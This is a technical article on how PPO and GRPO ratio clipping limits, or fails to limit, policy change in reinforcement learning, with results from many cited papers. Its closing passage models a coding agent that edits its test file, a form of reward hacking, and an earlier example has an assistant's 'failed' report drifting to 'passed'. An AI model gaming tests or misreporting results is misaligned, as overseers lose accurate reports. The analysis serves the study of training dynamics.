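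Dual clipping limits the weight to −3, but it also makes the gradient zero once the ratio passes 3, because the sample's contribution to the objective is then constant. An unwanted action with a ratio of 2.9 has a weight of −2.9, while one with a ratio of 3.1 has a weight of 0. The unwanted actions whose probability has risen the most therefore get no correction.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses a clip range of 0.8 to 1.28 and also gives zero gradient to every token whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 2, whatever its advantage. In a comparison on multiplication problems, the model continued to improve past 75 iterations with this objective, while an objective with importance ratios alone was less stable. This stability helps raise reward, but it doesn't return the policy to its earlier behaviour, because the tokens whose probabilities have changed most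 get no gradient.

It is less clear how much harm the large weights do. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, measured the ratios in a GRPO run on a 4-billion-parameter model. The average ratio was 1.0002, and only 0.215% of tokens had a ratio above 1.2, but the largest was about 40. They removed the minimum from the objective and clipped the ratio to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for both signs of the advantage. On three mathematics competitions, average accuracy rose from 34.5% to 38.3%, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 59.4% to 70.3%. Entropy at the end of training was about 0.39 instead of 0.036.

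Liu and Chen attribute the low entropy under GRPO to a few tokens with extreme ratios, but their own comparisons make this doubtful. Dual clipping with c = 3 gives zero weight to every negative-advantage token with a ratio above 3. This should have removed most of the damage, yet average accuracy was also 34.5% and entropy was 0.032. Raising the upper limit for negative advantages only from 1.2 to 1.3 lowered entropy to 0.045, and lowering ε to 0.1 made training crash. Ratios just above 1.2 seem to matter more than the extreme ones, or else the result is sensitive to the exact clipping settings. The experiments also cover only two small models from one family.

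### Training without the minimum

Without the minimum, a sample contributes clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A, and all four examples in the table have a weight of zero. An action whose probability has moved too far in the wrong direction therefore gets no correction from its own sample. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang and colleagues removed the minimum from PPO and from their own variant, which clips when KL divergence exceeds a limit. Both then failed on every simulated robot task in their tests. The researchers also counted the samples that had left the permitted region and whose contribution was worse than at the start of the update. These were much less common with the minimum, which fits their explanation that ratios get stuck on the wrong side without it.

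With ε at 0.2, Liu and Chen's objective is the same formula, and it outperformed GRPO. The most likely reason for the difference is how often the minimum affects the gradient. In Liu and Chen's language-model runs, almost all ratios stayed close to 1, so few tokens could lose their corrective gradient. In the robot tasks, ratios left the clip range far more often, so a sizeable part of each batch could lose it. If this is right, the minimum is essential when updates are large but may do more harm than good when they are small and the advantages are noisy. No experiment has yet tested this by varying the size of the updates.

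### The first gradient step

Since every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, the clip and the minimum have no effect there, and a sample's weight is simply A. The gradient is then

average of A × gradient of ln π

which is the ordinary policy gradient, the same formula that reinforcement learning used before PPO existed.

Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues tested this equivalence in *A2C is a special case of PPO* (2022). A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an older algorithm that takes one ordinary policy-gradient step on each batch. The researchers set PPO to take one step on each whole batch, matched its other settings to A2C's, and trained both from the same random seed to balance a pole on a cart. After 3,000 timesteps, the two programs had produced the same model.

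The clip also has no effect near the starting point. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by noting that 1 lies inside the clip range and the ratio changes continuously with the parameters, so a small enough parameter change keeps the ratio inside. Clipping therefore affects training only after earlier steps on the same batch have moved some ratios by more than 20%, or when the samples were already stale. The ICLR Blog Track article recommends checking that all ratios equal 1 on the first minibatch, since any other value means the program failed to reproduce the probabilities from sampling.

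Only the first gradient step in an update is certain to be free of clipping, which is one step of 320 in the original robot settings and one of 16 in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run also used each response only once per update, so only gradient steps on other responses could change a response's ratios before the program reached it. If a token's ratio had already passed 1.2 by then, training on other responses had made the model more likely to produce that token.

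The learning rate limits the size of the first step, as does any cap on the overall length of the gradient. OpenAI's PPO code, for example, shrinks the gradient whenever its length exceeds 0.5. Queeney and colleagues warn that too large a first step can still carry ratios far outside the clip range. On the next step, samples whose ratios left the range in their favoured direction have a weight of zero, which stops them from pushing further but does not bring their ratios back.

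## How far can the policy move in one update despite the clip?

A sample contributes no gradient once its ratio has left the clip range in the direction its advantage favours, but gradients from other samples can still move the policy. Clipping is intended to keep the policy near the old one, and papers on language models often treat it as a limit on the policy itself. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as "constraining how much the policy can change in a single update", and according to *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (2026), clipping the ratio constrains updates to a region near the old policy.

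### Why a clipped ratio can keep moving

Colletti and Holzinger (2026) proved in *KLip-PPO* that the clip produces the same gradient as a KL penalty applied to each sample. The penalty's coefficient is zero for most samples. For a sample whose gradient the clip sets to zero, the coefficient is exactly large enough to cancel the gradient the sample would otherwise contribute. The clipped objective and the penalty version gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated robot tasks. An ordinary KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the old one and pulls it back, but this one can only reduce a sample's gradient to zero.

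Other samples still change the shared parameters, so a clipped sample's ratio can keep moving. Wang and colleagues prove in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that a small enough step moves the clipped ratio further from 1 if the step's direction has a positive inner product with the direction that would push the ratio further out. They say the inner product might be positive because different samples can have similar gradients and because optimisers have momentum.

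Momentum can keep moving the policy after clipping has cut the gradient to zero. Adam, a popular optimiser, follows a running average of recent gradients. At its usual setting, each new gradient gets a weight of 10% and the old average keeps 90%. If a steady gradient suddenly drops to zero because the samples behind it have reached the edge of the clip range, the next steps are still 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 times the usual size, and so on, which adds up to about nine more full steps. The running average also carries over from one update to the next unless the program resets it, so the first gradient step on a new batch partly follows gradients from the old one.

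Wang and colleagues checked their theorem's condition on 1 million samples from benchmark tasks, and it held in 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task. The theorem covers only samples whose gradient the clip has set to zero. If the percentages also cover only those samples, the next step moves the ratio further out in a large minority of cases and leaves it unchanged or brings it back in the rest. The theorem does not bound how far a ratio can go, because it applies only to small steps along the plain gradient.

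For general tendencies, similar gradients across samples matter more than momentum. A tendency that appears in many rewarded responses, such as ending with a confident claim of success, is reinforced by all of them, while an odd phrase in one response is reinforced only by that response. Each token stops contributing to the gradient once its own ratio passes 1.2, but tokens that have moved less still contribute, and the resulting updates can also move tokens already past the limit. The clip is therefore likely to be weakest against changes that many samples have in common.

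In the experiments, the largest ratio in an update exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, even though the clip's upper limit was 1.2. On three robot tasks, more than 30% of all ratios were outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 when the update ended. The largest KL divergence in any sampled state also grew during training.

Clipping still made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues trained with ε at 0.6 or with no clipping, the largest ratios and KL were much higher, and both versions failed on all the robot tasks. With ε at 0.6, KL reached 40 in some states. To keep ratios within the range, they reversed the gradient outside it, so that a sample whose ratio has gone too far moves the ratio back. On most tasks, the reversed gradient had 0.3 times the usual strength. Far fewer ratios ended up outside the range, and performance was much better on four of six robot tasks. Even so, this method guarantees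 that ratios stay within the range only if the strength of the reversed gradient goes to infinity.

### What the ratio of one action leaves out

Suppose a coding assistant is reporting on its work and has just written "The tests". The rollout continued with "are", as in "are still running". After an update, the probabilities of the next token look like this:

| Next token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio |
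|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| failed | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| passed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |

PPO computes a ratio only for "are", and that ratio is exactly 1. But TV is 0.6 and KL is about 1.17, more than 100 times the limit of 0.01 in the TRPO experiments. If the probability of "failed" fell toward zero, KL would grow without limit while the ratio for "are" stayed at 1.

This is an instance of Wang and colleagues' other theorem, by which the KL divergence in a state can be infinite even if the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clip range. The theorem requires at least three possible actions, because with two, fixing the probability of one fixes the other. It also holds for robot policies that draw movements from a normal distribution, because the distribution can narrow sharply and shift its centre while the sampled movement stays as likely as before.

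The clip permits the changes described in the theorem, but gradient steps may rarely produce them. If a step changes only the score of "are", the probabilities of "failed" and "passed" rise or fall by the same factor. The swap in the table would need another cause, such as rewarded responses that said "passed" in similar situations. If a batch had many samples of the same state, some would include "failed", and the change would show up in their ratios. But deep into a long response, a state usually has only one sample.

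*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the ratio of every possible action stayed within the clip range, KL would be at most about ε²/2, or 0.02 when ε is 0.2. PPO doesn't guarantee this because it clips the ratios of sampled actions only, and clipping removes the incentive to move those ratios further but doesn't prevent it. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) examines this mismatch for language models and treats KL-based clipping as an alternative to ratio-based clipping.

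### What kept KL small in the robot experiments

If the clip does not bound the policy change, something else must explain why PPO usually trains well. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) looked for the explanation in OpenAI's PPO code and found nine techniques that the original paper leaves out or mentions only as details. Two directly affect step size, one by lowering the learning rate over the run and the other by capping the length of the gradient. Most of the others rescale or cap rewards, observations and value estimates, or change how the networks are initialized.

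"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" compared TRPO, standard PPO, and a PPO that kept the clip but omitted nine techniques common in PPO implementations, all on a simulated humanoid. Both PPO versions consistently exceeded the ratio limit, but their average KL stayed low compared with 0.07, the limit for TRPO in this experiment. This can happen because the probabilities of a few actions can change a lot while the average change over a batch stays small.

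The two PPO versions also differed in average KL, which rose throughout training in the stripped-down version but peaked about halfway and then fell in the standard one. Both used the same clipping formula, so the difference probably came from the other techniques. The falling learning rate is the obvious candidate, since it makes later steps smaller, but this experiment did not isolate its effect. In a separate test, Engstrom and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four techniques and found that reward scaling, a falling learning rate and the choice of starting weights each significantly affected reward. They did not measure KL in that test.

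They also removed the clip and searched for the best settings without it. Each entry in the table is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents, with the policy's learning rate in brackets, in units of 0.00001.

| Task | Clip and extra techniques | Clip only | Extra techniques only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3,292 (40) | 2,735 (10) | 2,867 (7.25) |
| Hopper | 2,513 (30) | 2,142 (17) | 2,371 (6) |
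| Humanoid | 806 (15) | 674 (9) | 831 (2) |

Without the clip, PPO did clearly worse than standard PPO only on Walker2d, and the confidence intervals overlap on the other two tasks. But the best learning rates without the clip were 5 to 7.5 times lower. The unclipped runs also limited the gradient norm, which the standard runs apparently did not.

This probably explains why Wang and colleagues found the clip necessary and Engstrom and colleagues did not. Wang and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.0003 for their robot tasks, and at that rate removing the clip was disastrous. With a much lower rate, the steps were small enough without it. If so, the clip mainly made a higher learning rate usable.

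In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) varied the number of passes over each batch. They trained Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with a learning rate that fell steadily from 0.0003 to zero. With the best-performing clip range, 0.9 to 1.1, the ratios still ran from about 0.007 to 4.48. At the low end, an action had become about 150 times less likely. The ratios kept growing as the number of passes increased, even with the same clip range and learning-rate schedule.

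They then dropped the clip and trained on the plain reweighted average. After each pass over the batch, they ended the update if the average of |ratio − 1| exceeded 0.25. Because this average is twice the TV, the threshold corresponds to an estimated average TV of 0.125. With five runs per task, the method beat clipped PPO and TRPO by a wide margin on Ant, Walker2d and two humanoid tasks. Another version, which kept the clip but ended the update when the estimated KL passed 0.01, also improved on ordinary PPO on several tasks. The ratios stayed well bounded under both stopping rules.

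Sun and colleagues derive their rule from a lower bound on the new policy's reward, but their experiments are better evidence for it than the bound. The bound subtracts a penalty proportional to the average of |ratio − 1|. With a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty is at least 99 times the largest gain the surrogate could predict for the same average, so the bound can't guarantee that any update is an improvement. The experiments show that stopping early keeps ratios from moving too far from 1 on these tasks, where clipping alone did not.

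### When the network stops distinguishing situations

A policy network turns each situation into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer converts into action probabilities. If two situations have very different representations, a gradient step on one should have little effect on the other. Clipping relies on this because it removes each sample's gradient separately. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) argue that PPO's trust region breaks down when representations become too similar.

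A network's feature rank is roughly the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation in its representations. As the rank falls, the representations of different states become more aligned, and so do their gradients. Wang and colleagues' condition for an update to push a clipped ratio further outside the clip range then holds systematically.

Moalla and colleagues use a toy policy to show how a ratio can move past the clip limit. The policy has two actions and represents each state by a single number. In this example, the number for state y is three times the number for state x, and the batch contains one sample from each state, both with a positive advantage for the same action. The old policy gives that action a probability of 0.27 in x and 0.047 in y. A step on either sample makes the action more likely in both states. The ratio in y reaches the clip limit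 of 1.2 first, so the sample from y stops contributing. The sample from x keeps contributing until its own ratio reaches 1.2, and by then the ratio in y is about 2.06. If the two numbers have opposite signs, a step on one sample makes the action less likely in the other state, and the action can end up less likely in one state than it was at the start.

The experiments covered six Atari games and four robot tasks, with two kinds of network for each robot task. Feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot setups. Performance eventually collapsed in three of the games and three of the robot tasks. More passes over each batch sped up the decline. After a collapse, the network gave nearly the same, almost uniform action probabilities in every situation, and further training could not repair it.

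*No Representation, No Trust* compared feature rank with the average of the ratios that had fallen below the clip range on the Atari game Phoenix. The two were not noticeably related while the rank was high, but once it fell to single digits, the average dropped much further below the limit. This fits the paper's proposal that a degraded representation makes the clip less effective, but a collapse could also cause low ratios in other ways. To test the proposal more directly, the paper added a penalty for changing the representation during an update. Rank rose, ratios went less far outside the clip range, and performance no longer collapsed on Phoenix or NameThisGame. Resetting Adam's running averages after each batch also reduced the excess ratios on Atari, but it did not prevent collapse.

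These results are strong evidence that poor representations weaken clipping near a collapse. Moalla and colleagues say that the causal link does not necessarily hold earlier in training. They tested small networks without normalisation layers, and none were transformers, the architecture language models use. Whether the same failure occurs in large language models is an open question. One reason to investigate is that *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* finds that a rank-1 part of the parameter change accounts for nearly all of the gain in reasoning performance. The useful part of the change is therefore concentrated in very few directions, although this finding concerns parameters, not representations.

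### Settings that limit a step

The most direct limit is the learning rate. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, so it usually moves each parameter by no more than about the learning rate in one step, however large the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and 320 gradient steps per update, a parameter can move by about 0.1 at most. How much this changes the action probabilities depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters.

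Limiting the length of the gradient caps the length of every step under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its gradient's size, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor changes almost nothing. The limit matters mainly when one minibatch has an unusually large gradient, for example because a few samples have the large negative weights that the minimum in PPO's objective allows.

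More gradient steps per batch multiply the effect of the learning rate and give the clip more steps in which to act. On the robot tasks, training made ten passes over each batch, so updates on some samples could repeatedly push the ratios of similar samples out of the clip range.

Only one of these settings, stopping when the measured KL passes a threshold, responds to how far the policy has moved. But the check usually comes after a gradient step or a whole pass over the batch, so the policy is already past the threshold when the update stops. The version Sun and colleagues describe keeps that policy and moves on to the next batch. TRPO instead shrinks a proposed step until it meets the KL limit before accepting it.

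A developer can also resize a finished update by multiplying the total parameter change by a chosen factor. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (Tan, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) tests this with factors from 0.1 to 4 on 14 tasks. A factor below 1 moves the parameters only part of the way, somewhat like the mixtures of Kakade and Langford, although mixing parameters doesn't guarantee a corresponding mixture of behaviours. A factor above 1 moves them further than optimizing the clipped objective did. Compared with heavily tuned PPO, the best factors improved reward by 5% to 10% on two of the three groups of tasks and did not improve it on the third. The size of an update can therefore be chosen separately from the clip range, and the clip range alone doesn't always give the best size.

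### What a KL budget proves

*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) analyses how clipping, value estimation and batch reuse interact. Its main theorem bounds the average squared gradient of expected reward over training. A small value means that the policy is, on average, near a point where small parameter changes no longer raise expected reward. The theorem assumes that the average KL from the behaviour policy stays within a budget κ after every gradient step. The training program has to meet this condition separately, because clipping does not guarantee it in this analysis.

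The bound contains two error terms proportional to κ. One covers the drift between the old policy's rollouts and those the new policy would produce, and has a factor of (1 + √H)², where H is the number of actions in a rollout. The other covers the distortion from clipping and has a factor of (1 + 1/ε)². For rollouts of 1,000 actions and ε = 0.2, these factors are about 1,064 and 36, so the drift term is about 30 times the clipping term.

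A narrower clip range isn't automatically more cautious. Reducing ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the clipping factor from 36 to 121. At a given KL, a narrower range removes the gradient from more samples, and the remaining gradient is a less reliable guide to what would raise reward. The factor is part of an upper bound on this distortion, and the actual distortion need not follow it. But in this theory, the KL budget, not the clip range, limits how far the policy moves.

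To meet the budget, Su and colleagues give a condition under which κ is at most a constant times (number of gradient steps × learning rate)². The bound is quadratic because the parameters can move a distance proportional to the number of steps times the learning rate, and KL grows with the square of that distance when it is small. Doubling either number can quadruple the KL. At the same learning rate, the bound for 320 gradient steps would be 400 times the bound for 16.

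Stopping when the KL measured on the batch reaches a threshold is not enough to satisfy the theorem. The KL budget applies to the average over all states the old policy would reach, while the measurement covers a finite batch that the policy has already been fitted to. Su and colleagues describe a calibrated stopping rule that does meet the condition.

The guarantee is still far from language-model practice. It assumes plain gradient steps instead of Adam, and Su and colleagues say it does not cover neural PPO in general. It also requires the policy to give every relevant action at least some minimum probability, and one version of the bound has a term that grows with the inverse square of that minimum. If the minimum were one in a million, that inverse square would be 10¹². The experiments are small illustrations on problems of two and eight steps. In the eight-step problem, clipping took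 effect with 64 gradient steps per batch but never with 16. This fits the earlier evidence that the clip matters mainly when an update contains many gradient steps.

### What has changed with language models

Most of the robot and game experiments used small networks. Engstrom and colleagues trained policies with two hidden layers of 64 units each and went through every batch ten times. Language-model training often uses each batch once or a few times, so a typical ratio moves much less. In the GRPO run that Liu and Chen measured, far fewer ratios left the clip range than in Wang and colleagues' robot tasks, but the largest ratio was about 40, compared with values around 4 in the control experiments. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely, and the probability of an unlikely token can grow by a much larger factor.

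The probability of a whole response can also change a lot while every token's ratio stays close to 1. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.5% more likely. Every ratio is 1.005, far from the limit of 1.2, so token-level clipping has no effect. But the probability of the response is the product of its token probabilities, so it becomes almost 150 times higher. Li and colleagues point out that the exact weight for an action late in a response is the product of the ratios up to and including that action, because the new policy must first reach the situation and then choose the action. The reweighted average in ordinary PPO uses only the last ratio.

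Developers disagree about which ratio to clip. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 use GRPO with token-level clipping, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld use GSPO, which computes one ratio for the whole response and clips all its tokens together. Their own method, EPIC, clips according to the running product of the token ratios and allows that product to drift further as the response gets longer. When they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics using samples from a much older version of the policy, EPIC's accuracy was 6.5 percentage points higher than GSPO's, and it also beat token-level clipping. This suggests that where in a response the policy drifts matters for training when samples are old. The comparison measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much less the policy moved in each update.

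## Which actions does the clip hold back, and which does it let through?

PPO uses the same clip range for every action, so the clip limits relative change in probability. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, a rewarded token with an old probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.012, while one that started at 0.5 keeps its gradient until 0.6. A token with an old probability above 0.833 can never reach the upper limit, because its new probability would have to be greater than 1.

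The lower limit also leaves common tokens the most room to change. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The ratio is 0.808, which is inside the clip range, although 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. In their contrasting example, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Less than 0.01 of the probability moves, but the ratio is 100, which is far outside the clip range.

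### Why rare tokens reach the limit first

Rare tokens have less room, and their ratios also move faster. If a gradient step raises a token's logit by 0.3, a token at 0.01 rises to about 0.0134, a ratio of 1.34, while a token at 0.9 rises only to 0.924, a ratio of 1.03. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is also larger for rare tokens, because it includes a factor of 1 minus the token's probability.

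*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) uses this relationship to predict that, among tokens with old probability p, the variance of the ratios should be roughly proportional to (1 − p)². A fit to training data gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2.

This bias against rare tokens, like every effect of the clip, appears only after the first gradient step on a batch, or when the samples were already stale.

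### Which tokens lose their gradient

Several teams have found that the clip mostly affects low-probability tokens. In their work on *DAPO*, a GRPO variant, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics and found that the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. In a GRPO run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qi and colleagues found that clipped tokens mostly had probabilities below 0.15 under the old policy.

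*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports clip rates by token probability for runs with 16 gradient steps per batch and a clip range of 0.8 to 1.3. The clip removed the gradient of 35% to 50% of tokens with old probabilities below 0.4, and 5% to 15% of those above 0.8. A token with an old probability above 0.8 cannot reach a ratio of 1.3, because its new probability cannot exceed 1. The clipped tokens in that group must therefore have come from below-average responses and lost more than a fifth of their probability within one update. Ratios above 1.2 were very rare in the GRPO run that Liu and Chen measured, so clip rates probably depend heavily on the training settings.

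Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO and examined which tokens were clipped at training step 50. In above-average responses, these were tokens with a ratio above 1.28, and in below-average responses, tokens with a ratio below 0.8. The 50 most frequent clipped tokens in above-average responses included digits, "+", "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead". Those in below-average responses included digits, "Wait", "However", "Thus" and "So". Qi and colleagues conclude that clipping interferes with the tokens that matter most for solving problems.

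The lists rank tokens by how often the clip affected them, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Digits and "the" are so common in written solutions that they would appear near the top of any such list for mathematics. A fairer comparison would use the share of each token's occurrences that the clip affected.

Qi and colleagues tested this more directly on the 1.7-billion-parameter model by switching off the clip for tokens whose probability under the old policy was below 0.1. Training reward rose substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made learning much faster at first, but reward later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both limits worked best.

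The lower limit therefore slows learning from failures that contain rare tokens, but it also keeps those failures from reducing a rare word's probability to almost zero in one update. When a failed attempt contains "Wait", PPO stops lowering that word's probability once it has fallen by a fifth.

### DPPO: limiting how much probability moves

Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which replaces the ratio test with an estimate of the distance between the old and new policies. DPPO removes a sampled token's gradient only if the advantage pushes the ratio further from 1 and the estimated distance at that token exceeds a threshold. The simplest estimate of total variation distance is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. An alternative groups all other tokens together and computes the KL divergence between the two policies over the resulting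 two outcomes.

The table shows how far a sample can push its own token under each rule before losing its gradient.

| Old probability | PPO, clip range 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, TV limit 0.2 | DPPO, KL limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.21 | 0.000025 to 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to nearly 1 |

Qi and colleagues argue that PPO restrains rare tokens too much and common tokens too little. The TV version mostly fixes only the first problem. A token's absolute change is its old probability times |ratio − 1|, so a change that stays within a 0.2 clip can never exceed a TV limit of 0.2. That limit would not stop their example of a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, a change of 0.19, but the KL version would, since the KL there is 0.18. Four of the five large mathematics experiments used the 0.2 TV limit. The GRPO baseline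 in those experiments had an upper ratio limit of 1.27, so the TV version was stricter only about rises in tokens with starting probabilities between roughly 0.74 and 0.8.

DPPO still did better than GRPO. In the earlier experiment with a reward model, GRPO's average reward was 36.7 after 150 training steps and 45.2 after 450, while DPPO's was 51 and 70. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DPPO's win rate was 79.9% against GRPO's 72.2%, and its lead was about four points after adjusting for length. In the five mathematics experiments, on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, both versions of DPPO trained faster than GRPO and ended with higher accuracy. GRPO's performance collapsed in one of the five experiments. DPPO also worked about equally well with TV limits from 0.10 to 0.20, while GRPO's results varied more with the choice of upper limit.

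The TV version almost only loosens the clip, so its success is good evidence that the clip holds back useful changes in rare tokens, but little evidence on whether common tokens need a tighter limit. An experiment by Qi and colleagues gives more direct evidence on that question. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without any clip on 1,460 mathematics problems, all of which the model could already solve some of the time, and performance eventually collapsed. Training stayed stable when they removed the gradient only for tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by 0.5 or more, which made up at most about 0.5% of the tokens. Raising that threshold to 0.8 did not keep training stable.

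This shows that large falls in the probability of common tokens can wreck training, but not that PPO allows such falls. A fall of 0.5 always brings the ratio to 0.5 or lower, and the clip would have removed the gradient by then. Whether the smaller falls that the clip allows are harmful remains untested.

DPPO's simple two-way estimates also share a weakness with the clip, since they only use the sampled token. In the earlier coding assistant example, "failed" and "passed" swapped probabilities while the sampled word "are" stayed at 0.2, so these estimates would be zero. A more detailed version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and would detect the swap. It performed about as well as the simple versions on mathematics, which suggests that such swaps are rare or don't affect accuracy much. They could still matter for honesty, which the experiment did not measure.

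### Wider limits for rare tokens

The simplest remedy is to raise the upper limit. Yu and colleagues set it to 1.28, a change they call "clip-higher", on the assumption that the upper limit keeps a model from exploring new ways of reasoning. They left the lower limit at 0.8 because they feared that lowering it would drive the probabilities of rare tokens to zero. The later collapse in Qi and colleagues' test without a lower limit supports that worry.

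Clip-higher is a small change that lets a token with probability 0.01 rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012, and its measured effect on accuracy was also small. Adding it raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%, while all the changes in DAPO together raised the score from 30% to 50%. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports that a higher upper limit turned the gradient by only 1.3 degrees. The main benefit may be to entropy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that clip-higher preserves entropy, and *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the lower limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it.

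Raising the clip's upper limit for all tokens still leaves the rarest tokens the least room to rise. *BandPO* (2026) points out that the largest allowed rise in a token's probability is proportional to its old probability, so it approaches zero for the rarest tokens, even though they could in principle rise the most. It therefore computes the limits from each token's old probability.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* proposes Adaptive Clip Policy Optimization (ACPO), which sets the limits from data instead. ACPO sorts the tokens in a minibatch into five groups by their probability under the old policy, then sets each group's ε to 0.2 plus three times the standard deviation of the group's ratios. If the standard deviation is 0.1, ε is 0.5 and the clip range is 0.5 to 1.5.

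With 2 gradient steps per batch, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ACPO averaged 39.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 38.7% with a version of DAPO's clip. With 16 steps, ACPO averaged 38.7% and the DAPO version 36.0%. ACPO also kept clip rates below 20% in every group. The tests covered only 3- and 7-billion-parameter models from a single family.

ACPO widens the clip limits when the ratios within a group are more spread out, because it treats that spread as noise. But large policy changes also spread the ratios out, so they widen the limits too. Once a group's standard deviation exceeds about 0.27, ε is greater than 1 and the lower limit has no effect, since a ratio can't be negative.

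It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from adapting the limits. In a test on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the researchers gave every token the widest upper limit that ACPO had used. With 16 gradient steps per batch, this scored 75.9%, compared with 74.4% for DAPO's clip and 76.3% for ACPO. The researchers take this as support for adapting the limits, but the wider limit alone gave more than three quarters of the improvement.

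### Changing the weight instead of the limit

In *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the AI company MiniMax reports that its early GRPO runs failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and traces the failure to the clip. The base model gave low probabilities to words such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", which often mark a point where the reasoning could take another path. After the first gradient step on a batch, the ratios for these words were often already past the limit, so the clip removed their gradient for the rest of the update, which had 16 rounds of gradient steps.

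MiniMax's Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) keeps every token's gradient and caps only the importance ratio that weights it. With a cap of 1.2, a token with a positive advantage whose probability has doubled gets a weight of 1.2 times its advantage, where PPO would give it zero. A token with an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 3 gets a weight of −1.2 instead of −3, so the cap also weakens PPO's strongest corrections. On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many training steps.

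CISPO relies on the assumption that training stays stable as long as no single weight is too large. Its objective doesn't stop a rewarded token's probability from rising throughout the update. Other teams have had mixed results with it. Qi and colleagues saw CISPO's performance collapse suddenly in one of their five mathematics experiments. In the ACPO tests on Countdown, its score fell from 74.3% to 55.1% when the number of gradient steps per batch rose from 2 to 16. The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, since MiniMax also used many.

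Wang, Liu and colleagues keep PPO's clip and change only the weight, inverting the ratio for tokens with a positive advantage. The token in their example, whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, would get a weight of 9 before the cap on large weights. A token whose probability had risen by a factor of 1.2 would get 0.83.

This rule does nothing for a rare token whose ratio has already passed the upper limit, because the clip still removes its gradient. It mainly helps tokens that became less likely during the update even though they appeared in a successful response. The rule assumes that these tokens should become more likely again, but some of them may belong to mistakes that the model later corrected.

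Wang, Liu and colleagues also tested the intermediate steps for one 4-billion-parameter model, and the results show where the gain over GRPO came from. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Weight for tokens with a positive advantage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Token's own ratio (GRPO) | 61.6 |
| 1 for every token, including those with negative advantages | 63.5 |
| Average ratio of the response | 64.0 |
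| 1/ratio | 65.0 |

More than half of the improvement came from dropping the ratio, which suggests that the exact form of the replacement matters less. The full method also raised the same model's average on a programming benchmark from 38.7 to 41.6.

### Rare words and rare strategies

These methods work on tokens or responses, while developers care about behaviours. How much the clip slows a rare behaviour depends on how that behaviour's probability is spread over tokens.

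The coding model edits the test file in 5% of its attempts. If this depends on a single token, such as "edit" instead of "fix", that token has a probability of 0.05 and loses its gradient at 0.06. But the model could also reach the same result through ten ordinary-looking decisions, such as opening the test directory or describing an assertion as outdated. If these were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 0.74 and could rise to 0.89 before the clip took effect. If all ten rose that far, the model would edit the test file in about 31% of its attempts (0.05 × 1.2¹⁰).

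| Number of decisions | Old probability of each | Upper limit for each | Strategy's probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 31% |
| 17 | 0.84 | none | no limit |

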